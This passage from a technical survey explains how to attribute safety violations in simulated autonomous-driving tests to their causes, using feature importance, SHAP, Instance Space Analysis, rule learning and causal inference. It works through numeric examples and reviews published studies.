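Both rules are correct, but a reader might conclude from the second that a wide gap is dangerous in fog. Rule-learning programs such as RIPPER can avoid this. They add conditions to a rule until it covers almost only violations, set aside the runs it covers, and start on the next rule. Here, the second rule would be just "a cut-in with dense fog".

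### Permutation importance and SHAP values

Most classifiers are too complex to read this way. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of hundreds of trees. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, works with any classifier. The analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each run gets another run's value for that parameter, and measures how much the classifier's error rate rises.

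Suppose a classifier has learned the cut-in example perfectly. Shuffling the cut-in column changes the value in half of the runs, and the new value changes the prediction in 3/4 of those, so the error rate rises from 0 to 37.5%. Shuffling only the gap or only the fog column instead raises it from 0 to 12.5%. The total indices, 0.80 and 0.27, have the same 3:1 ratio because the parameters are independent and the classifier makes no errors.

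*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP values, which explain a model's prediction for a single run. Each parameter's SHAP value is its share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction over all runs. The shares are calculated with the same averaging over orders as Shapley effects.

Take a run with a cut-in, a wide gap and dense fog. The average prediction is 3/8, and the prediction for this run is 1. To find the fog's contribution, we reveal the run's values one at a time:

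- If we reveal the fog first, the expected prediction rises from 3/8 to 1/2, which is an increase of 1/8.
- If we reveal it second, the increase is 1/4, either from 3/4 to 1 (after the cut-in) or from 1/4 to 1/2 (after the gap).
- If we reveal it last, the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1.

The fog's SHAP value is the average of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which is 7/24. The same calculation gives 10/24 for the cut-in and −2/24 for the gap, which is negative because a wide gap makes a violation less likely. These three values and the starting value of 9/24 add up to 1, the prediction for this run.

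Analysts often rank parameters by the average size of their SHAP values over many runs. In a single run, a positive SHAP value does not mean that changing the parameter would prevent the violation. For example, in a run with all three conditions, the fog has a SHAP value of 2/24, but the violation would still occur if the fog were cleared.

### Instance Space Analysis

Instance Space Analysis (ISA) selects a small set of features and uses them to draw a map of the tests. A feature can be a parameter that the tester set or something measured during the run. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, applied ISA to 28,946 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo, of which 12,930 ended in a collision or broke the safety distance. They described each scenario with 61 features and chose among them as follows:

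1. Remove features that nearly duplicate others, and those with only a very weak correlation with the outcome.
2. Group the remaining features into clusters that vary together.
3. Take one feature from each cluster, compress the set into two coordinates, and train a random forest to predict the outcome from these. Do this for every possible set and keep the one with the lowest error.
4. Draw each test as a point on a plane, arranged so that the outcome and each selected feature change as steadily as possible from one side to the other.

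The ten remaining features were the ego vehicle's braking and speed, the traffic light, the number of NPC vehicles, the number of obstacles, whether there was a pedestrian, and four measures of the distance, speed and size of other road users. On the map, unsafe scenarios were most common where the ego vehicle braked hard and started slowly, the light was green or absent, there were many obstacles, and the nearest obstacle was close.

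The ten selected features do not include rain, fog, wetness or time of day, but these may still have contributed to violations. The first step examines each feature by itself, so it can remove one that matters only in combination with others. In the cut-in example, fog and the narrow gap each have a correlation of only 0.26 with violations, so the 0.3 threshold used in a later ISA study would remove both. A classifier using only the cut-in would still find every violation, and three quarters of its predicted violations would be correct. Its F1 score would be 0.86, so a high score is possible even when the selected features leave out some that matter.

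Neelofar and Aleti also tested a lane-keeping system on 1,808 virtual roads in the BeamNG simulator. ISA selected three of the 15 features describing a road's shape: its median turn angle, number of right turns and length. They trained the classifiers on roads from one generator and tested them on roads from another, which is a harder test than holding out a random fifth of the data.

The map also shows which kinds of scenario are missing from the tests. The Apollo tests covered only about 33% of the area that the features' ranges allow, and the ranking may not hold in the rest of that area. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) developed this use of the map into a way to judge whether a set of tests is adequate.

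The later study, *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), describes 6,122 tests of BeamNG's lane-keeping system using 19 features of the road and 181 of the car's behaviour. The car left its lane in half of the tests. ISA selected five features of each kind. The road features were the road's length, the area its curves cover, and the maximum, minimum and standard deviation of its angles. The behaviour features were three measures of steering, the car's maximum altitude, and how much the activity of its electronic stability control varied.

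The table gives the F1 scores of the random forests in both studies.

| Tests | Features used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (Neelofar and Aleti) | ten selected by ISA | 0.870 |
| Apollo | chosen at random | 0.781 |
| Lane keeping (Neelofar and Aleti) | three selected by ISA | 0.774 |
| Lane keeping | chosen at random | 0.675 |
| Lane keeping (Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues) | five of the car's behaviour | 0.783 |
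| Lane keeping | five of the road | 0.889 |
| Lane keeping | all ten | 0.936 |

The selected features predict better than random ones, but a random choice still scores 0.781 on the Apollo tests. Many different sets of features therefore contain much of the same information, so ISA may select a feature that others could replace or reject one that is important. In the 2026 study, the number of left turns had the second-strongest correlation with the outcome among the 16 features that passed the first step, but ISA left it out of the final ten, probably because another feature represented its cluster.

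The 2026 scores also come from a sample with a much higher share of violations than the full data set, because Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues kept every failing test and discarded most of the passing ones. On this sample, with all ten features, 95.8% of the predicted violations were correct and the classifier found 91.5% of the real ones. About one in ten of the roughly 32,000 tests in the full set failed. If the classifier had the same error rates there, only about 71% of its predicted violations would be correct.

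### Why the ego vehicle's behaviour is not an environmental cause

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present their classifiers as a way to predict a test's outcome without running it. However, they note that the behaviour features are available only during or after the run. Before a run, a tester has only the road features, so the relevant score is 0.889, not 0.936.

These features cause a bigger problem for attribution because steering, braking and speed partly result from the ADS's own decisions. A tester can set the ego vehicle's initial speed, but its speed 10 seconds later depends on what the ADS perceived and how it reacted. If sharp steering often precedes a lane departure, the road may have required it, the controller may have overreacted, or the car may have been recovering from an earlier error. Maximum altitude is an even less direct sign of the cause. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues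 explain it by the car tilting in fast, sharp turns, which would make it a symptom of the manoeuvre that takes the car out of its lane.

A reaction that prevents collisions can look dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 200 runs contain a hazard. The ADS brakes hard in 90 of the hazardous runs and collides in 30 of those 90. It collides in all 10 of the hazardous runs in which it doesn't brake hard. None of the 100 harmless runs ends in a collision, but the ADS brakes hard in 5 of them. Over all the runs, the collision rate is 30/95 = 32% with hard braking and 10/105 = 10% without it. A classifier trained only on whether the ADS braked hard would assign a higher collision risk to runs with hard braking, although hard braking cut the collision rate in the hazardous runs from 100% to 33%.

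This could explain part of the Apollo result. Neelofar and Aleti suggest that sudden braking leads to rear-end collisions when the traffic light is green or there is none, because the vehicles behind are moving at full speed. That is plausible, but the ADS may also brake because a collision is already close, and the map would look similar. (Their feature list describes the braking as "initial", but they interpret it as sudden, hard braking during the scenario.)

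To find environmental causes, the analyst should fit the classifier only to parameters that the tester set. Measurements of the ego vehicle are useful in a separate analysis of how the ADS reacted, and may show an engineer which module to inspect.

### Failure models and spurious failures

Some failures come from invalid or unrealistic test inputs, not from a fault in the system. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call these failures spurious and use learned rules to find them. They tested aircraft controllers and a network router, but the same problem arises in driving tests, for example when a tester puts an NPC 3 metres ahead of a fast car.

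A failure model is a set of rules that describe when a system fails and when it does not. To learn these rules from as many tests as possible, Jodat and colleagues use surrogate models to label some tests without running them. Each test has a score that is negative if the system fails, and the surrogate predicts this score for new tests. If the prediction is 8 and the surrogate's typical error is 2, the true score is probably between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without running the test. If the prediction is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passing and failing scores, so the program runs the test and retrains the surrogate with the result. The program trains seven types of surrogate and uses whichever currently has the lowest error. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, then learns the rules from all the labelled tests.

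The rules correctly predicted the verdicts of 83% of new random tests on average over 16 system requirements. They identified 88% of the failures (recall), and 72% of the tests they predicted to fail did fail (precision). Rules learned from random tests alone, with the same time budget, had a recall of 83% and a precision of 57%.

To look for spurious failures, Jodat and colleagues kept only the rules for which every matching test in the data had failed. One rule was that an autopilot required to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds always failed if the aircraft's nose pointed steeply down and the throttle was almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot must raise the nose and open the throttle to climb, so this failure doesn't show a fault in the autopilot. Using the handbook, the researchers confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described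 spurious failures, but they could not decide about the other nine.

A network expert judged that all seven rules for the router described overload, in which poor performance is unavoidable. According to one rule, which was new to the expert, the router failed whenever the combined traffic in its three highest-priority classes exceeded 75% of their total maximum. The expert then checked the source code and confirmed that these classes had priority over the rest. RIPPER could learn this rule only because the researchers had given it sums of the traffic classes as features, as well as the individual values.

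A rule that always predicts failure may or may not be spurious. In the cut-in example, every cut-in with a narrow gap ends in a violation. If no driver could avoid a collision at that distance, the failures are spurious, but if a careful driver could, the rule describes a serious weakness. The failure rate is also uncertain when few runs match the rule. If all 10 matching runs failed, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, since even at that rate ten runs in a row would fail about 5% of the time.

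Jodat and colleagues prefer rules to decision trees partly because the rules are shorter. Decision trees with the settings of an earlier method produced 40% more rules, and these had 10% more conditions. The expert can check fewer, shorter rules more easily, and this check is the only step that separates spurious failures from real ones.

### Lift in Txt2Sce

Ji and colleagues' tool, Txt2Sce, uses lift rather than a trained classifier to link scenario elements to unexpected behaviour of Autoware. Lift is the violation rate among runs with a given condition divided by the overall violation rate, so a lift of 1 means no association.

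Ji and colleagues recorded five kinds of unexpected behaviour in their 1,832 runs: 185 failures to start, 58 misread signals or obstacles, 179 collisions, 223 failures to follow or complete the route, and 1,143 jerky or unnatural motions. For each kind, they list the position, number, type and actions of the NPCs, or the environmental factor, most closely associated with it. Planning errors, for example, were associated with an NPC in front of the ego vehicle.

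Lifts for different kinds of behaviour are not comparable, because a more common behaviour has a lower maximum lift. If each run counts at most once, jerky motion occurred in 62% of the runs, so even a condition that always produced it would have a lift of only 1/0.62 = 1.6. A condition that always prevented Autoware from starting would have a lift of 9.9.

High lifts can also arise by chance when there are many conditions and few runs of each. Txt2Sce generated 662 variants of the sequence of events. If each variant were run three times, with a 10% chance of a collision in each run, there would be a 48% chance that at least one variant collided in all three. That variant would have a lift of 10 even though it was no more dangerous than the others. An analyst should report the number of runs behind each lift and check the highest lifts with new runs.

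Lift does not account for other differences between runs with and without the condition. Txt2Sce partly addresses this by building its scenarios as a tree, in which each scenario adds one element to its parent. Comparing a scenario with its parent shows what happened when that element was added, which is much closer to an intervention. Using such comparisons, Ji and colleagues found that inserting a static obstacle raised Autoware's error rate by 36.9%, even though some of the obstacles did not block its path.

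But the tree always adds elements in the same order: weather, NPCs, traffic signals, events and obstacles. Comparing a scenario with its parent can therefore isolate the effect of weather only in scenarios without NPCs. If fog is dangerous only during a cut-in, this comparison will miss the danger. The analyst would have to compare scenarios from different branches that have the same NPCs and events but different weather. A single pair is also weak evidence, because the same scenario can get different verdicts in CARLA, the simulator Ji and colleagues used.

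Their paper also reports that making an NPC accelerate increased unexpected behaviours "by up to 278 times". It's unclear whether this is a ratio or the number of additional cases, and a ratio that large could easily come from a baseline with almost no failures.

### Choosing the next tests

A classifier can help choose the next tests even if its ranking of the parameters is wrong, because choosing tests only requires parameters to be associated with violations, not to cause them. To check whether it helps, testers can run the 100 scenarios with the highest predicted risk and 100 random ones. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second end in a violation, the classifier is useful for this purpose.

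Rules can also describe compactly where a system fails, or where two versions of it differ. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares an ADS with its updated version in CARLA. One of its rules describes scenes where the updated version performed moderately better on average: vehicles on the left travel at fairly steady speeds, and static obstacles are straight ahead or to the right. The researchers asked experts how easy each rule was to understand and whether it helped them decide which conditions to test next. A rule that is easy to understand and helps with that decision may still not explain why the versions differ.

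Prediction is less reliable when the tester changes the mix of scenarios or the ADS. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that a new ADS or simulator may require different features and a retrained classifier.

### Correlated parameters

A ranking is much less reliable when parameters vary together. Suppose again that the simulator wets the road whenever there is dense fog, and that a wet road has no effect on the ADS. A classifier can then predict every violation correctly from the fog, the wet road, or both. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rises when we shuffle each column.

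| The classifier predicts a violation if there is a cut-in and | Cut-in | Narrow gap | Dense fog | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a narrow gap or dense fog | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| a narrow gap or a wet road | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| a narrow gap, dense fog or a wet road | 37.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

All three classifiers classify every run correctly, but they attribute none, all or half of the fog's effect to the harmless wet road. More runs of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement, because none of them would have fog without a wet road.

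The same thing can happen with real data. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) ranks the factors behind predicted crash risk on ordinary roads. In a model with 64 features, rush hour had an average SHAP value of 0.004, compared with 0.159 for poor lighting, because the hour of the day and a marker for night contained much of the same information. When the researchers removed the correlated features and kept only a few broad factors, rush hour ranked first by all four methods they tried.

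Correlation between features can also make them seem more important than they are. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, created data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, so they knew the correct ranking. Two of the features had a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three independent features of the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the ranking was correct.

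Shuffling creates combinations that never occurred in the data. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. In the driving example, it produces dense fog over a dry road. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions there may be poor, and the resulting errors raise the feature's permutation importance.

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) finds the opposite effect. The more correlated variables there are, the faster the importance of each one falls towards zero, so less informative variables that are independent of them can rank higher. The two results are compatible because Hooker and Mentch kept each feature's true weight fixed, whereas in the 2013 analysis the correlated variables contain overlapping information, so each needs less weight as more are added.

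Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a feature and retraining the model, or shuffling a feature only among cases that are otherwise similar. Both methods avoid the impossible combinations, but neither can separate the effects of fog and a wet road if the two occur in exactly the same runs. If we remove one and retrain, the classifier uses the other and loses no accuracy, so both seem unimportant. As with sensitivity indices, the remedy is to vary the two separately in new runs or treat them as one parameter.

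### When equally good classifiers disagree

Two classifiers can rank the parameters differently even when no parameter is an exact copy of another. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, which Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that this makes it unclear which model to interpret. Combining the models into one larger model may not help, since there may be many equally good combinations.

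*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured how much the ranking depends on the choice of tree. For standard data sets, none of them about driving tests, it compared the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 of the best trees. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 for a diabetes data set, but 0.02 and −0.22 for two others. Using the 100 best trees instead of one raised these values to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

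An analyst should therefore not rely on a single classifier. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) measures a variable's importance across all the models that fit about equally well. It takes less computation to fit several types of classifier to random resamples of the runs and report each parameter's range of ranks. Fog is clearly a useful predictor in those runs if it ranks between first and third in every fit, but if its rank varies from second to ninth, the data don't support a ranking.

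### Predictors that are not causes

Even a stable ranking may contain parameters that have no effect of their own. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) predicts injury severity in real crashes of automated vehicles. For crashes with minor or no injuries, the other party's movement had the largest SHAP values, but the month also contributed. The month cannot itself affect injuries, but it may stand in for weather, daylight or traffic, or for changes in the vehicles and their software over the year.

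Road length probably plays a similar role in the lane-keeping tests. In the 2026 study, it had the strongest correlation with the outcome of any feature (−0.71), with the car leaving its lane more often on short roads. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say that length does not directly influence how the car drives, and that the car typically fails at a sharp curve after a long straight. The generators may have put such curves on short roads more often. If so, a longer road with the same curve would be just as dangerous. A tester could check this by adding a straight stretch after the curve and rerunning the test.

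## Using causal models to separate causes from associations

The surest way to find out whether a parameter causes violations is to change it and run the test again. Sometimes this is impossible or impractical because the runs are already finished or the tester can't set the parameter. A causal model lets an analyst use existing runs to estimate how changing the parameter would affect violations. The estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and the analyst can check only some of them against the data.

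### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it may affect directly. The arrows must not form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect instead of allowing for one.

Take the version of the cut-in example in which the simulator wets the road whenever there is dense fog. The graph has arrows from the cut-in, the gap and the fog to the violation, and one from the fog to the wet road. There is no arrow from the wet road to the violation. The two are still associated, because the fog affects both:

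wet road ← fog → violation

This is called a back-door path, because it starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause.

In the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable that the tester sets. If the tester keeps the road dry, fog no longer affects its wetness, the back-door path disappears, and the violation rate stays the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effect of an intervention from a graph and ordinary data. Its most widely used result is the adjustment formula.

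### Adjusting for the gap in search-generated runs

Suppose a search has produced 1,000 runs of the cut-in example, and a cut-in occurs in every run. The search tended to change the gap and the fog together, so most runs have both conditions or neither.

| Narrow gap | Dense fog | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 450 | 450 |
| yes | no | 50 | 50 |
| no | yes | 50 | 50 |
| no | no | 450 | 0 |

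All 500 foggy runs end in a violation, compared with 50 of the 500 clear ones, so the violation rate is 90 percentage points higher in fog. Much of this difference is due to the gap, which is narrow in 90% of the foggy runs but only 10% of the clear ones.

To remove the gap's contribution, we compare foggy and clear runs that have the same gap. Fog makes no difference when the gap is narrow, and raises the rate by 100 points when it is wide. Half of the runs have each kind of gap, so the average effect is 50 points. The general formula is

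P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

Here Y is the outcome, X is the supposed cause, and the sum runs over the values z of the variable we adjust for. In the example, it gives

- P(violation | do(fog)) = 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1
- P(violation | do(clear)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The plain comparison uses P(z | x) instead of P(z), so it weights the two gaps by how common each is in clear runs. This gives 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.1.

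The fog and the gap both depend on how the search chose its tests, and neither causes the other. The back-door path is therefore fog ← search → gap → violation, and adjusting for the gap blocks it. A real search may vary ten parameters together, and the analyst must then adjust for every other parameter that affects violations. This usually requires a statistical model, because few runs share exactly the same values.

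The result also depends on how common narrow gaps are. If only a fifth of cut-ins on the road have a narrow gap, P(z) should be 0.2 for a narrow gap and 0.8 for a wide one, and the effect of fog is 80 points.

Adjustment can't make up for missing runs. If the search had produced 500 runs with both conditions and 500 with neither, there would be no clear-weather runs with a narrow gap to compare with the foggy ones. Even with the numbers in the table, the adjusted estimate relies heavily on the two groups of 50. If outcomes were equally noisy in all four groups, the estimate from these 1,000 runs would be only about as precise as one from 360 runs split evenly among the groups.

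### When a plain comparison is enough

If the tester drew the parameters independently at random, a plain comparison is enough, because no arrows in the graph point into the parameters and so there are no back-door paths to block.

Adjustment is necessary for search logs, and for recorded data in which conditions occur together, such as fog and darkness. It is also necessary for variables that arise during a run, even if the tester set every parameter at random. In the earlier example of 200 runs, the collision rate was 32% when the ADS braked hard and 10% when it did not. The presence of a hazard affected both the braking and the collisions. Half of the runs had a hazard, so adjusting for it gives

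- P(collision | do(brake hard)) = 30/90 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 17%
- P(collision | do(not brake hard)) = 10/10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50%

Hard braking lowers the collision rate by 33 percentage points, although it appears to raise it by 22. The analyst can see this only if the log records which runs had a hazard.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for every variable in the log can hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose fog delays braking, and late braking leads to collisions. If we compare only foggy and clear runs in which the ADS braked at the same moment, fog will seem harmless, because we have removed the delay through which it causes collisions.

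A false effect can appear when we adjust for something that two variables both influence. Suppose the tester sets road wetness independently of everything else, and wetness still has no effect on violations. The vehicle shows a warning light if the road is wet or if another car cuts in. Among runs with the light on, every dry run must have had a cut-in, so its violation rate is 3/4. Only half of the wet runs had one, so their rate is 3/8, and a wet road seems to halve the violation rate.

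The back-door criterion avoids both mistakes. The variables we adjust for must not include any effect of the supposed cause, and together they must block every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. A path with such a variable, like the warning light, is already blocked, and adjusting for the variable or any of its effects opens the path.

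Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, applied the criterion to slippery roads. They drew a detailed graph of what affects the friction between tyres and road, and of how low friction, which they define as a coefficient of 0.4 or less, makes a situation more dangerous. They measure the danger by comparing the braking and steering that the driving task requires with what the vehicle can achieve. From the graph, software found a set of nine variables that is sufficient for adjustment:

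- the tyres' type, temperature, pressure and wet grip
- the vehicle's speed, slip angle and longitudinal wheel slip
- the planned steering and planned acceleration

The weather is not on the list, even though rain and frost make roads slippery. The criterion requires only enough variables to block the back-door paths, not every cause of low friction. For example, if rain also makes the vehicle slow down, that back-door path runs through the vehicle's speed, which is already on the list.

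Koopmann and colleagues did not estimate the effect of friction, but testers can use the example to plan which variables to log before they collect any data. The example also shows how much a graph may have to leave out. Koopmann and colleagues assume that no other vehicle affects the ego vehicle's behaviour, because including other road users would probably create loops. If the ego vehicle brakes, the driver behind reacts, and the ego vehicle may react in turn. A graph can represent this only with a separate node for each variable at each moment, which they leave to future work.

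### Measuring the effects of three triggering conditions

Neurohr later used CARLA to estimate the effects of three possible triggering conditions: poor light, parked cars that block the view, and heavy rain. The ego vehicle drives straight through an urban junction while a cyclist turns left without giving way. Neurohr drew values for the speeds, positions, parked cars and weather evenly from their ranges and ran 900 combinations. The outcome was how hard the ego vehicle had to brake. The average causal effect is the mean outcome if we impose the condition minus the mean outcome if we remove it, and the relative effect is the first mean divided by the second.

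| Condition | Average effect on required braking | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high light | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| View blocked by parked cars | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Heavy instead of light rain | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The figures for a blocked view imply that required braking increases from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². The graph can help here even though the parameters were random. The tester chose the number and position of the parked cars, but whether they blocked the view also depended on the positions of the ego vehicle and the cyclist, which can affect the required braking in other ways too. Neurohr calls the software implementation preliminary and gives no margins of error.

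The estimate for rain is near zero because, as Neurohr points out, CARLA does not implement the effect of rain. The estimate may be correct for the simulator, but it is not evidence that the ADS can cope with rain on a real road.

### Testing CARLA with a hand-drawn graph

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), by Foster and colleagues at the University of Sheffield, uses one hand-drawn graph to test three requirements. They ran two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage, each with a trained driver that uses sensor data and a privileged driver that gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator.

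The first requirement was that CARLA's public benchmark applies the correct penalties. Its driving score is

penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share driven outside the lane)

The penalty factor is 1 for a run without infractions and lower otherwise. Suppose a vehicle runs a red light, for which the factor is 0.7, completes 80% of the route and drives 10% of it outside its lane. Its score is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. If we ignore the driving outside the lane and divide the score by 0.8, the factor appears to be 0.63 instead of 0.7.

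In a regression, an analyst can avoid this error by including an interaction term, which is the product of two variables. When Foster and colleagues included the term, every penalty they could estimate matched the published one exactly. Without it, the estimates for CARLA Garage's trained driver were 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.48 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, so the test would have wrongly reported two faults.

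An interaction term is just as useful for attributing violations. A regression fitted to the 1,000 cut-in runs without one estimates that fog has an effect of 50 points at either gap. That is the correct average, but the actual effect is 0 points with a narrow gap and 100 with a wide one.

The second requirement was that the model of the ego vehicle should not affect infractions. The researchers compared a Lincoln saloon with the much smaller BMW Isetta. With the BMW, the penalty factor fell by 0.11 for both trained drivers, meaning they drove worse. This is plausible because their training data came only from the Lincoln. The falls were similar (0.12 and 0.10) when the researchers used only half of the runs, with the Lincoln on one set of routes and the BMW on another. That comparison is fair only if the two sets of routes are equally difficult.

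TCP's privileged driver did slightly better in the BMW, by 0.013. Some scenarios placed the ego vehicle where it was already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the BMW, the smaller car. The vehicle model therefore affected the number of infractions, but not by changing how well the system drove.

### Using an instrument when a variable is missing

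For the third requirement, Foster and colleagues tested whether a newer version of CARLA needs more computing time to simulate one second of driving. Heavy traffic is a confounder because it can lengthen both the simulated journey and the computing time. CARLA doesn't record traffic numbers, and without them an analyst usually can't adjust for this confounder.

An instrumental variable can get around this. It is a variable that affects the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. Foster and colleagues used route length. They divided its effect on computing time by its effect on simulated time, which gives the effect of simulated time on computing time if all the relationships are linear.

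A tester could use the same method for the lateral gap. The actual gap in a run may differ from the one requested, and whatever changes it may also affect the collision risk. The requested gap can serve as an instrument if the tester sets it at random. Suppose that requesting 1 metre less reduces the actual gap by 0.8 metres and raises the violation rate by 12 percentage points. Reducing the actual gap by 1 metre then raises the violation rate by 12/0.8 = 15 percentage points. This calculation requires that the requested gap affect violations only through the actual gap.

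To check the method, the researchers also obtained the traffic numbers by modifying TCP and reading CARLA Garage's code. The table lists the computing time in seconds per simulated second, first for the older version and then for the newer one.

| Driver | With the instrument | Adjusted for traffic | Without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | 4.47 → 6.83 | 4.52 → 6.68 | 4.52 → 6.68 |
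| TCP, privileged | 3.89 → 6.31 | 3.84 → 6.18 | 3.83 → 6.18 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | 6.41 → 8.52 | 6.78 → 9.01 | 6.78 → 9.01 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | 7.75 → 8.38 | 7.16 → 7.81 | 7.16 → 7.81 |

The newer version is slower in every row. But the unadjusted estimates are almost identical to the fully adjusted ones, while the estimates from the instrument differ from the adjusted ones by up to 0.59 seconds. The differences are largest for CARLA Garage, which always created 120 vehicles and at most one pedestrian. Because traffic varied so little, there was hardly any confounding to remove, and the instrument only added error. The experiment shows that the method can give usable estimates, but not that it corrects a serious bias.

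The two methods gave different verdicts on the last driver. The researchers counted a change as real only if the 95% intervals for the two versions did not overlap. The intervals from the instrument were just separate, but the adjusted ones overlapped slightly, so the newer version passed under adjustment. This rule is too strict, because the adjusted estimates differ by 0.65 seconds, with a margin of about 0.50 if they are treated as independent, which is still evidence of a slowdown.

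### Learning a graph from test results

Drawing a causal graph takes knowledge of the system, so some tools try to learn the graph from data. Many learning algorithms look for variables that are independent, either overall or once other variables are known. In the original cut-in example, the gap and the fog are independent over all runs but associated among the runs with violations. This pattern shows that the violation is a common effect of the two, so both arrows must point towards it. Often the data don't determine which way an arrow points. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, the pattern of independence is the same as if C affects B and B affects A.

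Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a test generator called CART on this idea. They applied it to the driving system Pylot in CARLA. Each test has 16 inputs, including the road type, weather, target speed and the presence of other vehicles, and the tool checks six requirements, such as avoiding collisions and reaching the destination in time. CART works in a loop:

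1. Learn a causal graph from the tests run so far, and fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
2. Take one of the most dangerous tests and choose an input to change. Half of the time, this is the input with arrows to the most requirements, and otherwise it is a random one.
3. For each possible value of that input, use the model to predict what would happen if the tester set it.
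4. Run only the test with the worst predicted outcome in the simulator, and add the result to the data.

Generating a test took about 7 seconds on average, and running one took about 9 minutes.

Learning a graph in this way requires several assumptions. Each variable must be independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The data must include every common cause of any two variables in the graph. Independence in the data must also reflect the structure of the graph, an assumption called faithfulness, which fails when effects cancel out. In the *Paracosm* experiment, where fog prevented collisions but made the car stand still, an algorithm given only the combined failure rate might leave out the arrow from fog.

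CART's published graph has an arrow from road type to target speed, which Giamattei and colleagues use to explain confounding. But the tester sets both, so changing the road type would not change the target speed. The arrow must come from how the tests were chosen, from a restriction on which values can occur together, or from chance. Adjusting for road type may still be sensible, but the arrow does not describe how the ADS drives.

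The researchers compared CART with random testing and three search methods, running each 20 times for two hours. One of the search methods, SAMOTA, also uses a fast model to avoid unpromising runs, but its model is purely predictive. The table gives the results when the goal was to find as many violations as possible.

| Method | Tests supplied at the start | Average violations found |
|---|---|---|
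| CART | 100 | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 9.45 |
| SAMOTA | none | 9.10 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 8.80 |
| Random | none | 5.25 |
| FITEST | none | 4.90 |
| MOSA | none | 4.50 |

With 100 initial tests, CART found significantly more violations than any rival method. With 39 initial tests, its lead over SAMOTA could be due to chance. More than half of the violations in the top row were failures to cover the required distance, and no method broke the pedestrian rule in any run. When the goal was to break as many different requirements as possible, CART with 100 initial tests typically broke three of the six, while the other methods typically broke two. The two hours do not include the initial tests. At 9 minutes each, 100 of them would take about 15 hours.

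These results support CART as a test generator, but are weak evidence that its graphs are correct. CART and SAMOTA differ in how they combine the six requirements, as well as in whether their models are causal. Giamattei and colleagues also compared the models directly, and CART's had a prediction error of 5%, against 15% for SAMOTA's (although SAMOTA ranked the tests slightly better). But they used randomly generated tests, in which setting an input is equivalent to observing it, so a model could predict the results well without separating causes from associations.

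The paper returns to association when it discusses individual failures. It lists ten tests that broke the rule on distance from other vehicles, nine of them with a bicycle or motorcycle nearby, and suggests that two-wheelers may trigger a fault. It lists only two passing tests for comparison, and one of those also has a two-wheeler. The suggestion is worth testing, but supporting it would require comparing runs that differ only in whether a two-wheeler is present.

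### One graph for each scenario

Causal-Fuzzer, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), learns a new graph from every run. It divides the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 zones and records at each moment which zones contain an NPC. It also records whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or doing none of these, and whether the ego vehicle or an NPC causes a collision. The graph links these 39 yes-or-no variables. The tool uses the graph to calculate causal effects, which it then uses to choose which NPCs to change most often. In one scenario, an oncoming car has an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.73 for a car in the next lane.

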